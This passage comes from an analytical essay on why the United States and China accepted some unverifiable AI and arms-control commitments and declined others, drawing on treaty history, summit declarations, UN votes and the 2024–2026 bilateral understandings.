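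Rivals will sometimes accept a limit on nuclear weapons without verification, as the United States and Russia did in the Moscow Treaty of 2002. Each promised to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012, but the treaty had no verification provisions of its own. George W. Bush had already decided on the American cuts and intended to make them without a treaty. He agreed to a formal one only because Russia insisted. Until 2009, both countries could also learn a good deal from inspections under the older START treaty.

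Some unverified commitments did lead to large changes. In autumn 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap its nuclear artillery shells and short-range nuclear missiles and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships. Gorbachev replied within days with similar promises. Neither asked for inspections, and together they withdrew thousands of weapons. But with Germany reunited and the Warsaw Pact gone, short-range weapons in Europe had lost most of their purpose, and the US government worried about who would control the Soviet ones. Bush could make the cuts first because they were worth making even if Gorbachev did nothing in return.

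A government also needs less confidence in its rival when betrayal would do it little harm. In the earlier example, each cautious government assigned a value of 0 to holding back while the other raced, and it held back only if it was at least two thirds confident that the other would too. If a reliable fallback raised that value to 3, one-third confidence would be enough. If the fallback raised it to 4, which is what each government gets when both race, holding back would be at least as good as racing however little it trusted the other. Nuclear deterrence gave the United States this kind of fallback when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Both countries kept all their missiles under the 1998 pledge, and the United States kept its indictments and its threat of sanctions in 2015.

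| Unverified commitment | What it cost the signatories | Fit with existing policy | Protection if the other side cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Little for the United States; potentially a great deal for the Soviet Union, which cheated | American policy since 1969; contrary to secret Soviet policy | Nuclear deterrence and research on defences |
| US–China pledge on missile targets, 1998 | Almost nothing | American missiles already had no targets in China loaded from day to day | Missiles that crews could re-aim in minutes |
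| US–Russian Moscow Treaty, 2002 | Little for the United States | Bush had already planned the American cuts | Large remaining arsenals; START inspections until 2009 |
| US–China pledge on commercial hacking, 2015 | Little for the United States; more for China | Stated American policy; partly in line with Xi's military reforms | Sanctions, indictments and better computer security |

These are selected cases, and how much a promise requires a state to give up is easier to judge in hindsight. They still suggest a narrower version of the verification explanation than its advocates usually give. Governments readily exchange promises they can't check if keeping them requires little sacrifice or if they could tolerate being cheated. The two promises in the table that required one side to give up something it wanted, in 1972 and 2015, are the two that ended in well-founded accusations of cheating.

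A cap on training compute would require both countries to give up something they want. If one side cheated and built superintelligence, the other might have no fallback comparable to a nuclear arsenal, so the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system, gives little reason to expect an unverified cap. But the two governments have also signed promises with less substance than a hotline or a statement of principle, and with no means of checking compliance, so it is hard to blame verification when they fail to agree on either.

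## Which AI measures needed no verification, and how many were left unpursued?

Between 2023 and 2026, the United States and China could have joined at least sixteen measures on AI that required no inspections. Eleven were declarations or UN resolutions, two were series of official talks, and three were confidence-building measures that researchers had proposed. None of them limited AI development, and if either side had broken its promise, the other would have suffered little harm. If verification were the only obstacle to agreement, the two governments should have agreed to nearly all of these measures, but they agreed to fewer than half.

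### Three proposals from researchers

Inspectors under the INF Treaty used a neutron sensor to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that no instrument can similarly show whether a military AI system is dangerous. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and point instead to a 2020 proposal by Michael Horowitz and colleagues that the leading AI countries use confidence-building measures to be more open about their military AI research. Horowitz later ran policy on emerging technologies at the Pentagon under Biden, so the idea had an advocate inside the government.

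Researchers have also suggested an incidents agreement for autonomous systems, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. In that agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised not to stage mock attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions, and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong. A captain could see whether the other ship was following the rules, so nobody needed inspectors. A version for autonomous systems would set out how to treat an uncrewed vessel or aircraft, and what to do when one strays or malfunctions. In December 2016 a Chinese naval vessel picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China kept it for five days while diplomats argued. The two governments had already agreed on rules in 2014 for encounters between their warships and military aircraft, and adding a supplement on autonomous systems would have been a small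 step. The channel for AI incidents that they set up in 2026 lets one government warn the other but sets no rules of conduct.

Another proposal is advance notice of tests. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. Satellites can detect an unannounced launch, so each side can partly check that the other is keeping its promise. They can't detect a test of software, so notices about AI would depend more on trust. Such notices would also reveal something to a rival about the pace of a weapons programme. Still, a missed notice would do little harm. In September 2024 China told the Americans beforehand that it was about to fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, although no agreement with Washington required it to, but there is no equivalent for AI.

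The third proposal, an exchange of safety practices, has gone furthest, though mostly through unofficial channels. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a Sandia National Laboratories report (Camp and Bachman, 2025), cites a count of eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI between 2022 and spring 2024, two of which dealt specifically with the safety of the most advanced models. A longer-running series, hosted by Brookings and Tsinghua University, has produced a shared glossary of AI terms, which future negotiators would need. But most participants in these dialogues came from foreign policy or the armed forces, and few were engineers who could compare ways of testing a model.

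Officials could take this over. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that both governments already have ways to assess AI systems, the United States through its standards agency and China through its licensing of chatbots. Agreeing on common tests would be largely technical work. But armed forces and spies want some of the abilities most worth testing for, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Even an exchange of safety practices can therefore involve secrets, though each side could choose what to share.

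Neither government appears to have formally offered the other any of these three measures before 2026, so no official had to refuse one and explain why.

### What both governments backed

In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. More than 60 countries signed its "call to action", including both the United States and China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. The text endorsed responsible military use of AI and bound nobody. Human rights experts complained that it did not address AI-guided drones. (A later Reuters story, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), has China staying out in 2023, but reports from the time list it among the signatories.)

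Both governments also signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, with 26 other countries, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. The signatories agreed to identify the risks of the most advanced models and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks. In March 2024 China was one of 123 co-sponsors of the first UN resolution on AI, an American text that encouraged safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. In July the United States supported a Chinese resolution on closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries, and China's ambassador publicly thanked Washington for its "positive role".

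The verification explanation predicts that countries will sign declarations such as these four texts. American restrictions on China's access to advanced chips did not prevent the signing, and the same was true later in Shenzhen. But the texts required so little that signing them is poor evidence of wanting to go further.

### One round of talks in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 to exchange views on risk, not to negotiate limits. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and the departments of State and Commerce. China's came from its foreign ministry and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, but also from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. On paper, China's delegation was less purely diplomatic than Brookings'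 complaint about mismatched delegations suggests.

The two governments published very different accounts of the meeting. Washington raised China's "misuse of AI". Beijing complained of American "restrictions and pressures", which Camp and Bachman take to mean chip export controls. It also wanted the UN to lead on global rules. Neither government complained that it could not check what the other was doing.

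American officials had hoped for an early result on nuclear weapons. Less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, asked China and Russia to declare that only humans would decide to use them, as the United States, Britain and France had already done, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. The meeting produced no such declaration. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, discussed AI safety with Xi in August, but the two countries held no second round of talks before Biden left office. By April 2025 the Trump administration had not said whether it wanted one. The two governments started a new dialogue only in 2026, and neither seems to have explained publicly why the first one lapsed.

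On 17 July 2024 China's foreign ministry announced that it was postponing the next round of separate consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. Its spokesperson, Lin Jian, said the United States was entirely responsible. The first round, in November 2023, had dealt mainly with nuclear weapons, but the consultations were also a natural place to discuss AI in nuclear command. The suspension did not formally cover the Geneva talks, so it did not necessarily end them as well.

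Arms sales to Taiwan may not have been China's only reason for refusing the talks. American officials had already complained that China would not respond substantively to their ideas for reducing nuclear risks. Beijing has long treated secrecy about its smaller arsenal as protection, so the transparency–security trade-off could have made the talks unwelcome even without the arms sales. If so, a problem closely related to verification contributed to a refusal that officials attributed to Taiwan.

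### Declarations on military AI

At the summit in The Hague, the United States had also presented its own rules, which became the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. There were initially 12 proposals, including designing military AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' copy of the declaration says military AI must comply with international law and operate within "a responsible human chain of command and control". Each government would judge its own compliance.

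Fifty-five countries had endorsed the declaration by April 2025, but China had not. Camp and Bachman found no detailed public reason for this, but they suspect that Beijing did not want to narrow its military options. Chinese delegates said only that major powers should use such technologies prudently and responsibly. The United States then dropped its own initiative. The endorsing countries had held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

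The second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a 20-point "Blueprint for Action" that more than 60 countries endorsed, including the United States. China declined, and Just Security reports that China's main objection was to wording on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control those decisions. Nobody could have checked either promise, and the means of checking did not improve between September and November, so something else made the difference, perhaps the exact wording or the fact that an American president was asking.

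By the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the Americans had lost interest as well. Four weeks earlier the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, had published an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and would allow any lawful use of AI. The summit's "Pathways to Action" affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. Governments would share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", which let them decide what to withhold. Even so, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at first. The list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, without the United States or China. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from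 RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, this was the first of the three summit documents that neither power supported.

Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. These reasons explain the general reluctance better than the refusals by the United States and China. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the summit, in which delegation head Li Chijiang argued that weapons should always remain under human control. The ministry also said that China would stay out of any AI arms race. These positions are close to what the declaration contained, and the ministry did not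 explain why China had declined it.

### Two votes at the United Nations

Governments explain their positions more often at the UN, where they can attach a statement to a vote. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved two resolutions on military AI, and the full Assembly adopted both in December. One encouraged countries to address the opportunities and risks of military AI and arranged a three-day meeting in 2026 to discuss them. It passed by 167 to 5, according to the United Nations. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi in opposing it in committee, after supporting a similar resolution a year earlier. China was not among the opponents.

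In their *Explanation of vote*, American diplomats objected that the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". They said that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, and that the United States was already the "gold standard" for the responsible use of AI. Klare connects the vote with Trump's talk of a race for global dominance in AI. This is plausible, since the same administration made both arguments, but the diplomats' statement does not mention China or a race, and its main complaint is about the UN.

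The other resolution, on nuclear weapons, demanded that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made also on behalf of Britain and the United States, said they opposed the resolution because its text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. It also repeated the three governments' commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. China's reasoning was similar, according to RSIS's *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

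Neither a US–China race nor the difficulty of verification explains this vote well. Britain and France voted with the United States, and India and Pakistan abstained with China. All nine nuclear powers may have objected to other countries making demands about their arsenals.

The United States kept its position on the UN after its relations with Beijing improved. On 25 November 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, another UN committee approved a draft affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. The United States and the European Union objected, and the vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The count below excludes the draft because a committee's approval does not make it an Assembly resolution.

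### Paris in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 France hosted a summit on AI that ended with a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed it and promised in general terms to make AI open, ethical, safe and trustworthy. The United States and Britain declined. Britain said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The closest thing to an American explanation is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could paralyse the development of AI, and asked for international rules that would foster the technology rather than strangle it. He also said that the AI future would be won by building, not by hand-wringing about safety, which is the kind of race language that Ó hÉigeartaigh describes.

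France tried again on 9 November 2026 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Signatories agreed to work on common methods for evaluating advanced models, share warnings about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Companies promised to have ways to shut down their own models. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and lists nine governments and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six governments and ten companies the day after the meeting. Neither list includes the United States or China, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions. Neither government seems to have explained this publicly.

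The Paris Call is unusual among these texts because it names verification as an area that urgently needs results. A government wary of inspections might have disliked this, although signing would not have let Chinese officials into American data centres or American officials into Chinese ones. The outside evaluators it describes would examine companies' models under the oversight of national authorities, and developers would have to support these evaluations only "where appropriate".

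### Did any official cite verification?

Between them, the two governments declined one or more of these measures eleven times, counting China's abstention and its suspension of the arms control consultations. They seem to have given no specific reason for five of those decisions. Reasons for the other six are on record, if Vance's speech counts as one and analysts have reported China's two objections correctly. None of the six reasons was that the other side's compliance could not be verified.

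American officials raised verification in autumn 2025 when they thought it mattered, but they did not use it as an argument against agreements on AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear weapons, delivered to the disarmament committee in October, says that verification can "help prevent one side from cheating", though the United States voted against a new group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament because of its cost. Four days earlier, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) had predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. In September, Trump had told the General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention.

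The nearest thing to such an argument came from Jin Liang, a reporter for *Beijing Daily*, a newspaper of the Communist Party's Beijing committee. After the A Coruña summit, Jin wrote that military AI involves secrets that make international rules extremely hard to verify and enforce, so each side worries that the other will cheat. According to Geopolitechs, Jin also gave several other reasons, including Washington's wish to keep its lead and Beijing's fear that Western countries would entrench theirs. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. Neither Jin nor Brekelmans was speaking for the American or Chinese government.

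Jin's article suggests how the verification explanation might apply to declarations. If a government expects to keep its word and its rival to cheat, it will expect an unverifiable promise to restrict only itself. But in 2023 both governments endorsed the call to action in The Hague, which was equally unverifiable, and the United States wrote the Political Declaration and persuaded dozens of other countries to endorse it. The worry about cheating was just as reasonable then, so it can't by itself explain why the two governments later refused similar texts.

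The reasons officials give for refusing a measure may not be the ones that decided it. In two cases, the choice of forum was at most part of the reason. American diplomats said in November 2025 that they would welcome discussion of military AI outside the UN, but three months later the United States declined to endorse the A Coruña document, which came from outside the UN. China has long wanted the UN to be the main forum for AI governance, yet it abstained on the UN resolution about AI in nuclear command.

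Diplomats' silence about verification is good evidence that it did not block the declarations, but almost no evidence about whether it would have blocked a cap on training compute. They had little reason to mention verification when they declined a text with nothing to verify. The Geneva talks lasted one round and never reached limits on AI development, where negotiators would have had to discuss inspections.

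### The count

| Measure and proposer | What it involved | United States | China | Reason given for declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague call to action, 2023 (REAIM summit) | Responsible use of military AI | Signed | Signed | – |
| Political Declaration, 2023 (United States) | Human chain of command, lawful use, safeguards | Endorsed; stopped work on it in 2025 | Declined | No detailed reason |
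| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (Britain) | Shared study of risks from advanced AI | Signed | Signed | – |
| UN resolution on trustworthy AI, March 2024 (United States) | Safe AI for sustainable development | Sponsored | Co-sponsored | – |
| UN resolution on the AI gap, July 2024 (China) | Help for developing countries | Supported | Sponsored | – |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, 2024 (REAIM summit) | 20 points on military AI | Endorsed | Declined | Wording on nuclear decisions |
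| Paris summit statement, 2025 (France) | Open, safe and sustainable AI | Declined | Signed | Fear of excessive regulation |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 (Netherlands and South Korea) | Discussion of risks; a three-day meeting | Voted against | Did not oppose | Sovereignty, innovation, UN control |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 (Mexico) | Human control of nuclear command | Voted against | Abstained | Too little on the benefits of AI |
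| A Coruña Pathways to Action, 2026 (REAIM summit) | Human responsibility, testing, training | Declined | Declined | None found |
| Paris Call, 2026 (France) | Common evaluations, incident alerts, shutdown mechanisms | Declined | Declined | None found |
| Geneva talks on AI, 2024 (both) | Exchange of views on risk | One round | One round | None found for the lapse |
| Arms control consultations, 2023–24 (both) | Talks mainly on nuclear weapons | Willing to continue | Suspended | Arms sales to Taiwan |
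| Incidents agreement for autonomous systems (researchers) | Rules for encounters and malfunctions | Not pursued | Not pursued | Nobody had to give one |
| Notice of tests (researchers) | Warning before testing military AI | Not pursued | Not pursued | Nobody had to give one |
| Exchange of safety practices (researchers) | Sharing methods of testing and oversight | Unofficial only, until 2026 | Unofficial only, until 2026 | Nobody had to give one |

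Both governments backed four of the sixteen measures. Only one government rejected another four, and neither supported three. The two series of talks each stopped after one round, and the researchers' three proposals never became formal offers. Adding the 2024 nuclear statement and the 2026 dialogue, incident channel and Shenzhen understanding would raise the number both backed to eight out of twenty.

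"Largely unpursued" therefore accurately describes the researchers' proposals but not the whole list. Governments drafted, debated and voted on all eleven declarations and resolutions. The United States or China helped write several of them, but the two countries rarely agreed to the same text.

Washington and Beijing both backed four of the five texts that governments put forward between February 2023 and July 2024, but none of the six that came later had the support of both. The list is a selection and leaves out resolutions that the Assembly adopted without a vote, so the real change was probably less abrupt. The American shift came with the new administration in 2025, but China had already declined two texts by then. None of the eleven texts called for one country to inspect another, so a growing difficulty of verification can't have caused the change.

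## Why were some unverified commitments signed and others declined?

While the United States and China were turning down international texts on AI, they were making similar promises to each other. Between November 2024 and November 2026 they announced a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and an understanding about military decisions. "Signed" describes these loosely, because neither government seems to have published a jointly signed text of any of them. Each government announced the first three separately, and the only known account of the military understanding comes from an American official.

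### Human control over nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's summary, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons. American officials had been asking Beijing for such a statement since at least May.

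The promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons required little change from either country. American policy already required a human in every step critical to a president's decision to use them. China has always reserved that decision for its top leaders, and there is no public sign that it planned to hand any part of it to software. Neither side could verify the other's compliance without examining its nuclear command system, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

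The statement also does not specify how much the human has to do. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that American missiles were on their way, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false. Suppose a future system gathers the warnings, ranks the responses and gives a president four minutes to approve one. A human would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would have little chance to judge whether the warnings were false, as Petrov did.

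### The dialogue and the incident channel

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI. They announced it again in September, during Xi's visit to Washington. By then, officials had discussed AI at trade consultations, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described those discussions as candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Americans proposed an alert system at the consultations for AI incidents that threaten national security.

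On the morning of the summit, 24 September, Trump played down what would come of it. He said that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to a statement quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi said in the talks that day that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*, a report by 李 and 颜 (2026) for the Chinese state news agency. He also wanted them to continue their dialogue, prevent malicious uses of AI and keep the technology under human control. Xi did not ask for limits on development, so Trump's description of China's position was incomplete but not clearly wrong.

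The White House published the American version of the outcome in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published its version the next day, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
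|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

These differences hardly matter in practice, but the names are evidence of what the two leaders agreed. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's own text, published within a day, uses "AI". The name was one of the few parts of the outcome that outsiders could check. Either the White House overstated what Xi had agreed to, or Beijing did not think the agreement applied to its own documents.

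Neither government defined "incident". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers by mistake, Beijing might consider that an incident, a crime for the police, or a private matter for the company. If Chinese spies used the same agent to break in deliberately, Beijing would not report it, and neither text says that it should.

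AI comes seventh in the Chinese list of eight results, after cooperation against drugs and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The list ends with a promise from the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups for helping to keep disputes from escalating.

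### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding on military AI in a CNBC interview, which AsiaOne reported. He gave it two different scopes in the same sentence, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". He also said that no major operation should begin without a human.

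The broader version would require both countries to change their current practices. Since 1980 American warships have carried guns that can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without an order, because a human would often be too slow. Chinese warships have similar guns. A rule about major operations would not affect these guns. It would also not specify whether an officer has to approve each target or only the operation as a whole.

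The Chinese accounts contain neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it always under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view rather than an agreement between the leaders, and does not mention military decisions. The fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The only agreement it records is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

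Bessent's account may still be accurate. Official Chinese summaries omit a great deal, and China's delegate had told the A Coruña summit in February that weapons should always remain under human control. But both governments put the nuclear promise in writing after the Lima meeting, while only the United States described a military promise after Shenzhen, and it did so in a television interview. American officials had also twice described China's position that autumn in words that Beijing did not repeat, once on leaving AI "exactly where it is" and once on the name "super intelligence". The Shenzhen understanding is therefore the weakest of the four commitments, and China could easily deny later that it had made it.

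Trump's description was even vaguer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be. He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November exchange. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and on 17 November EconoTimes reported that the exchange was still due. Neither Chinese account of Shenzhen mentions a session. Officials may have met separately before the end of the month, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. A promise to meet is among the easiest to check, but the September texts do not say who had to attend or what they had to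 discuss, so it is hard to tell whether the two governments kept this one.

### What the accepted promises had in common

None of the four commitments limits what either country may build. Keeping them requires little sacrifice, at least on the narrower reading of Shenzhen, and none followed an advance in verification. Engineers began testing verification equipment on racks of AI chips in 2026, but it checks what the chips are computing. It would not help establish whether an officer had approved a strike or a government had kept quiet about an accident.

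Politics changed much more. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reported that prominent people in technology and politics had called for stricter AI regulation for weeks before the September summit. A week before Xi arrived, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) said AI governance was expected to be on the agenda, though its headline also said that each country saw the other as the problem. In November *Qiushi*, the Party's journal, warned about losing control of AI.

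But relations in general were also improving. Xi pointed out in September that the two presidents had visited each other's countries within half a year, which had never happened before, and the two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Governments that want a successful summit look for results that require few concessions, such as a dialogue on AI. The warmer relationship could therefore explain the dialogue without any new fear of AI. It explains the incident channel less well, because Washington proposed the channel and a government has little reason to ask for one unless it expects incidents. The leaders were looking for things to agree on because relations had improved, and worry about AI probably influenced what they chose.

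Neither change explains why the two governments kept declining international texts on the same subjects.

| Subject | Declined by one or both | Accepted by both |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use | Seoul Blueprint, September 2024 (China declined); UN resolution, 2025 (United States voted against, China abstained) | Lima statement, November 2024 |
| Human responsibility for military AI | A Coruña document, February 2026 (both declined) | Shenzhen understanding, November 2026, by Bessent's account |
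| Warnings of serious incidents | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 (both declined) | Incident channel, September 2026 |

In each row, neither side could have verified the other's compliance with either kind of promise, so the difficulty of verification can't explain the different results. Political attention can't fully explain them either. The Paris meeting took place only ten days before the one in Shenzhen, and both governments were already as worried about AI then as they would be at the summit.

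The United States and China made all the accepted promises only to each other, so they could choose the wording, and no other country was in a position to ask how they were carrying them out. The Trump administration was open about preferring this arrangement. Stan reports that in the week of the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, welcomed dialogue with other countries but said that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This preference fits the American votes at the UN better than China's refusals, since Beijing says that it wants the UN to lead.

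The comparison is rough because the texts in each row differed. The Paris Call also asked companies to accept outside evaluators, and the A Coruña document covered testing and training as well as human responsibility. The two governments did not always need a bilateral promise either, since both signed the declarations at The Hague and Bletchley in 2023. But the rows show that each government could accept these ideas without verification when the setting suited it.

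### The case for talking without signing

The week before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the American free-market think tank R Street published *AI Dialogue with China*, which defends declining unverified commitments. The paper welcomes talks but warns that they can turn into formal limits, which restrain a country that keeps its word and help one that does not. Its examples are Japan, which openly left the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated in secret. R Street blames both failures on the difficulty of verification and on how little a country lost by breaking the agreement, and thinks the same risks are high for AI. Warships can be measured by tonnage, but counting a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) is a poor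 way to measure its abilities, and a research programme that complies with a treaty looks just like one that does not.

The naval example does not support this argument well. The limits were easy to check without inspectors, and Japan announced its withdrawal two years before it took effect. In 1934 the US Navy was still smaller than the treaties allowed, because Congress had not paid for all the ships, so the treaties can't have been the main cause of its weakness. The Soviet example is much stronger, although the United States had given up its own biological weapons before it signed and lost little by keeping its promise. On AI, R Street is right that parameters are a poor measure and that nobody can reliably check research. But a limit could apply to training compute or chips, which inspectors can count at declared sites.

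R Street also objected to Bessent leading the American side. It argued that a finance ministry should not set technical norms for AI safety and might agree to binding commitments just to have something to announce. So far, however, the announcements from the summits have contained very few binding commitments.

Everything the two governments agreed in 2026 is among R Street's recommendations, which include continuous dialogue, voluntary norms, crisis channels and a consensus on military AI. Its model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it values for communication in a crisis and not as a step towards treaties. This reasoning supports accepting unverified commitments while refusing unverified limits, but it can't justify declining the A Coruña document, which limited AI development no more than the Shenzhen understanding did.

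The fear of drift has some basis in history, since the hotline agreement of June 1963 came less than two months before a treaty that restricted nuclear tests. People who want limits on AI would call that sequence a success. But since 2024, the two countries' promises on AI have expanded from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general without becoming more binding.

### Does an unchecked promise bind the more open country harder?

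A government may keep a promise that nobody verifies if it has to worry about journalists, courts and whistleblowers. Let *g* be what the government would gain by breaking its promise, *q* the chance that the public or the other side finds out, and *c* the harm it would suffer if they did. The government keeps its promise if *g* is less than *q* × *c*.

Suppose either government would lose 10 units of benefit if it were caught breaking a promise, and that a breach has a 60 per cent chance of being exposed in the United States but only 10 per cent in China. The expected loss from cheating is then 6 for the United States and 1 for China, and each government keeps a promise only if it would gain less than that by breaking it. Both would keep a promise if the gain from breaking it were 0.5, only the United States would if the gain were 4, and neither would if it were 8. The unfairness that critics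 fear therefore arises only for promises in the middle range, where the gain from cheating is large enough to tempt the more secretive government but not the more open one.

The actual chances are unknown, and the gap may be smaller than this. American intelligence agencies learn things about China that the Chinese press does not report, and an American president may not care much about being caught. Still, Western governments took until 1989 to get proof that the Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking also looks like a middle-range promise, since China had more to gain from breaking it than the United States did.

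The Lima statement is at the safe end. A government that let software launch nuclear weapons would gain almost nothing and could bring on a catastrophe, so it would have little reason to cheat even if nobody could find out. Skipping a dialogue also brings little gain. The Shenzhen understanding is safe today if it covers only major operations, but that could change if wars become so fast that the side that waits for human approval loses. The gain from breaking the promise could then rise past China's threshold and later past America's. A cap on training compute would start in the middle range or above it. Verification would help by raising *q* in the more closed country, where it is lowest.

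### False assurance

A promise can also do harm if it makes a government less wary of its rival, but there is little sign of that so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent warned against having "illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Politicians who speak this way about a rival are unlikely to become less wary because of a promise about human control.

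The incident channel is riskier in this respect, because officials may read too much into its silence. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious AI incident in China in a given year, and that Beijing would report 30 per cent of such incidents. If the year passes without an alert, the chance that an incident took place anyway is

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

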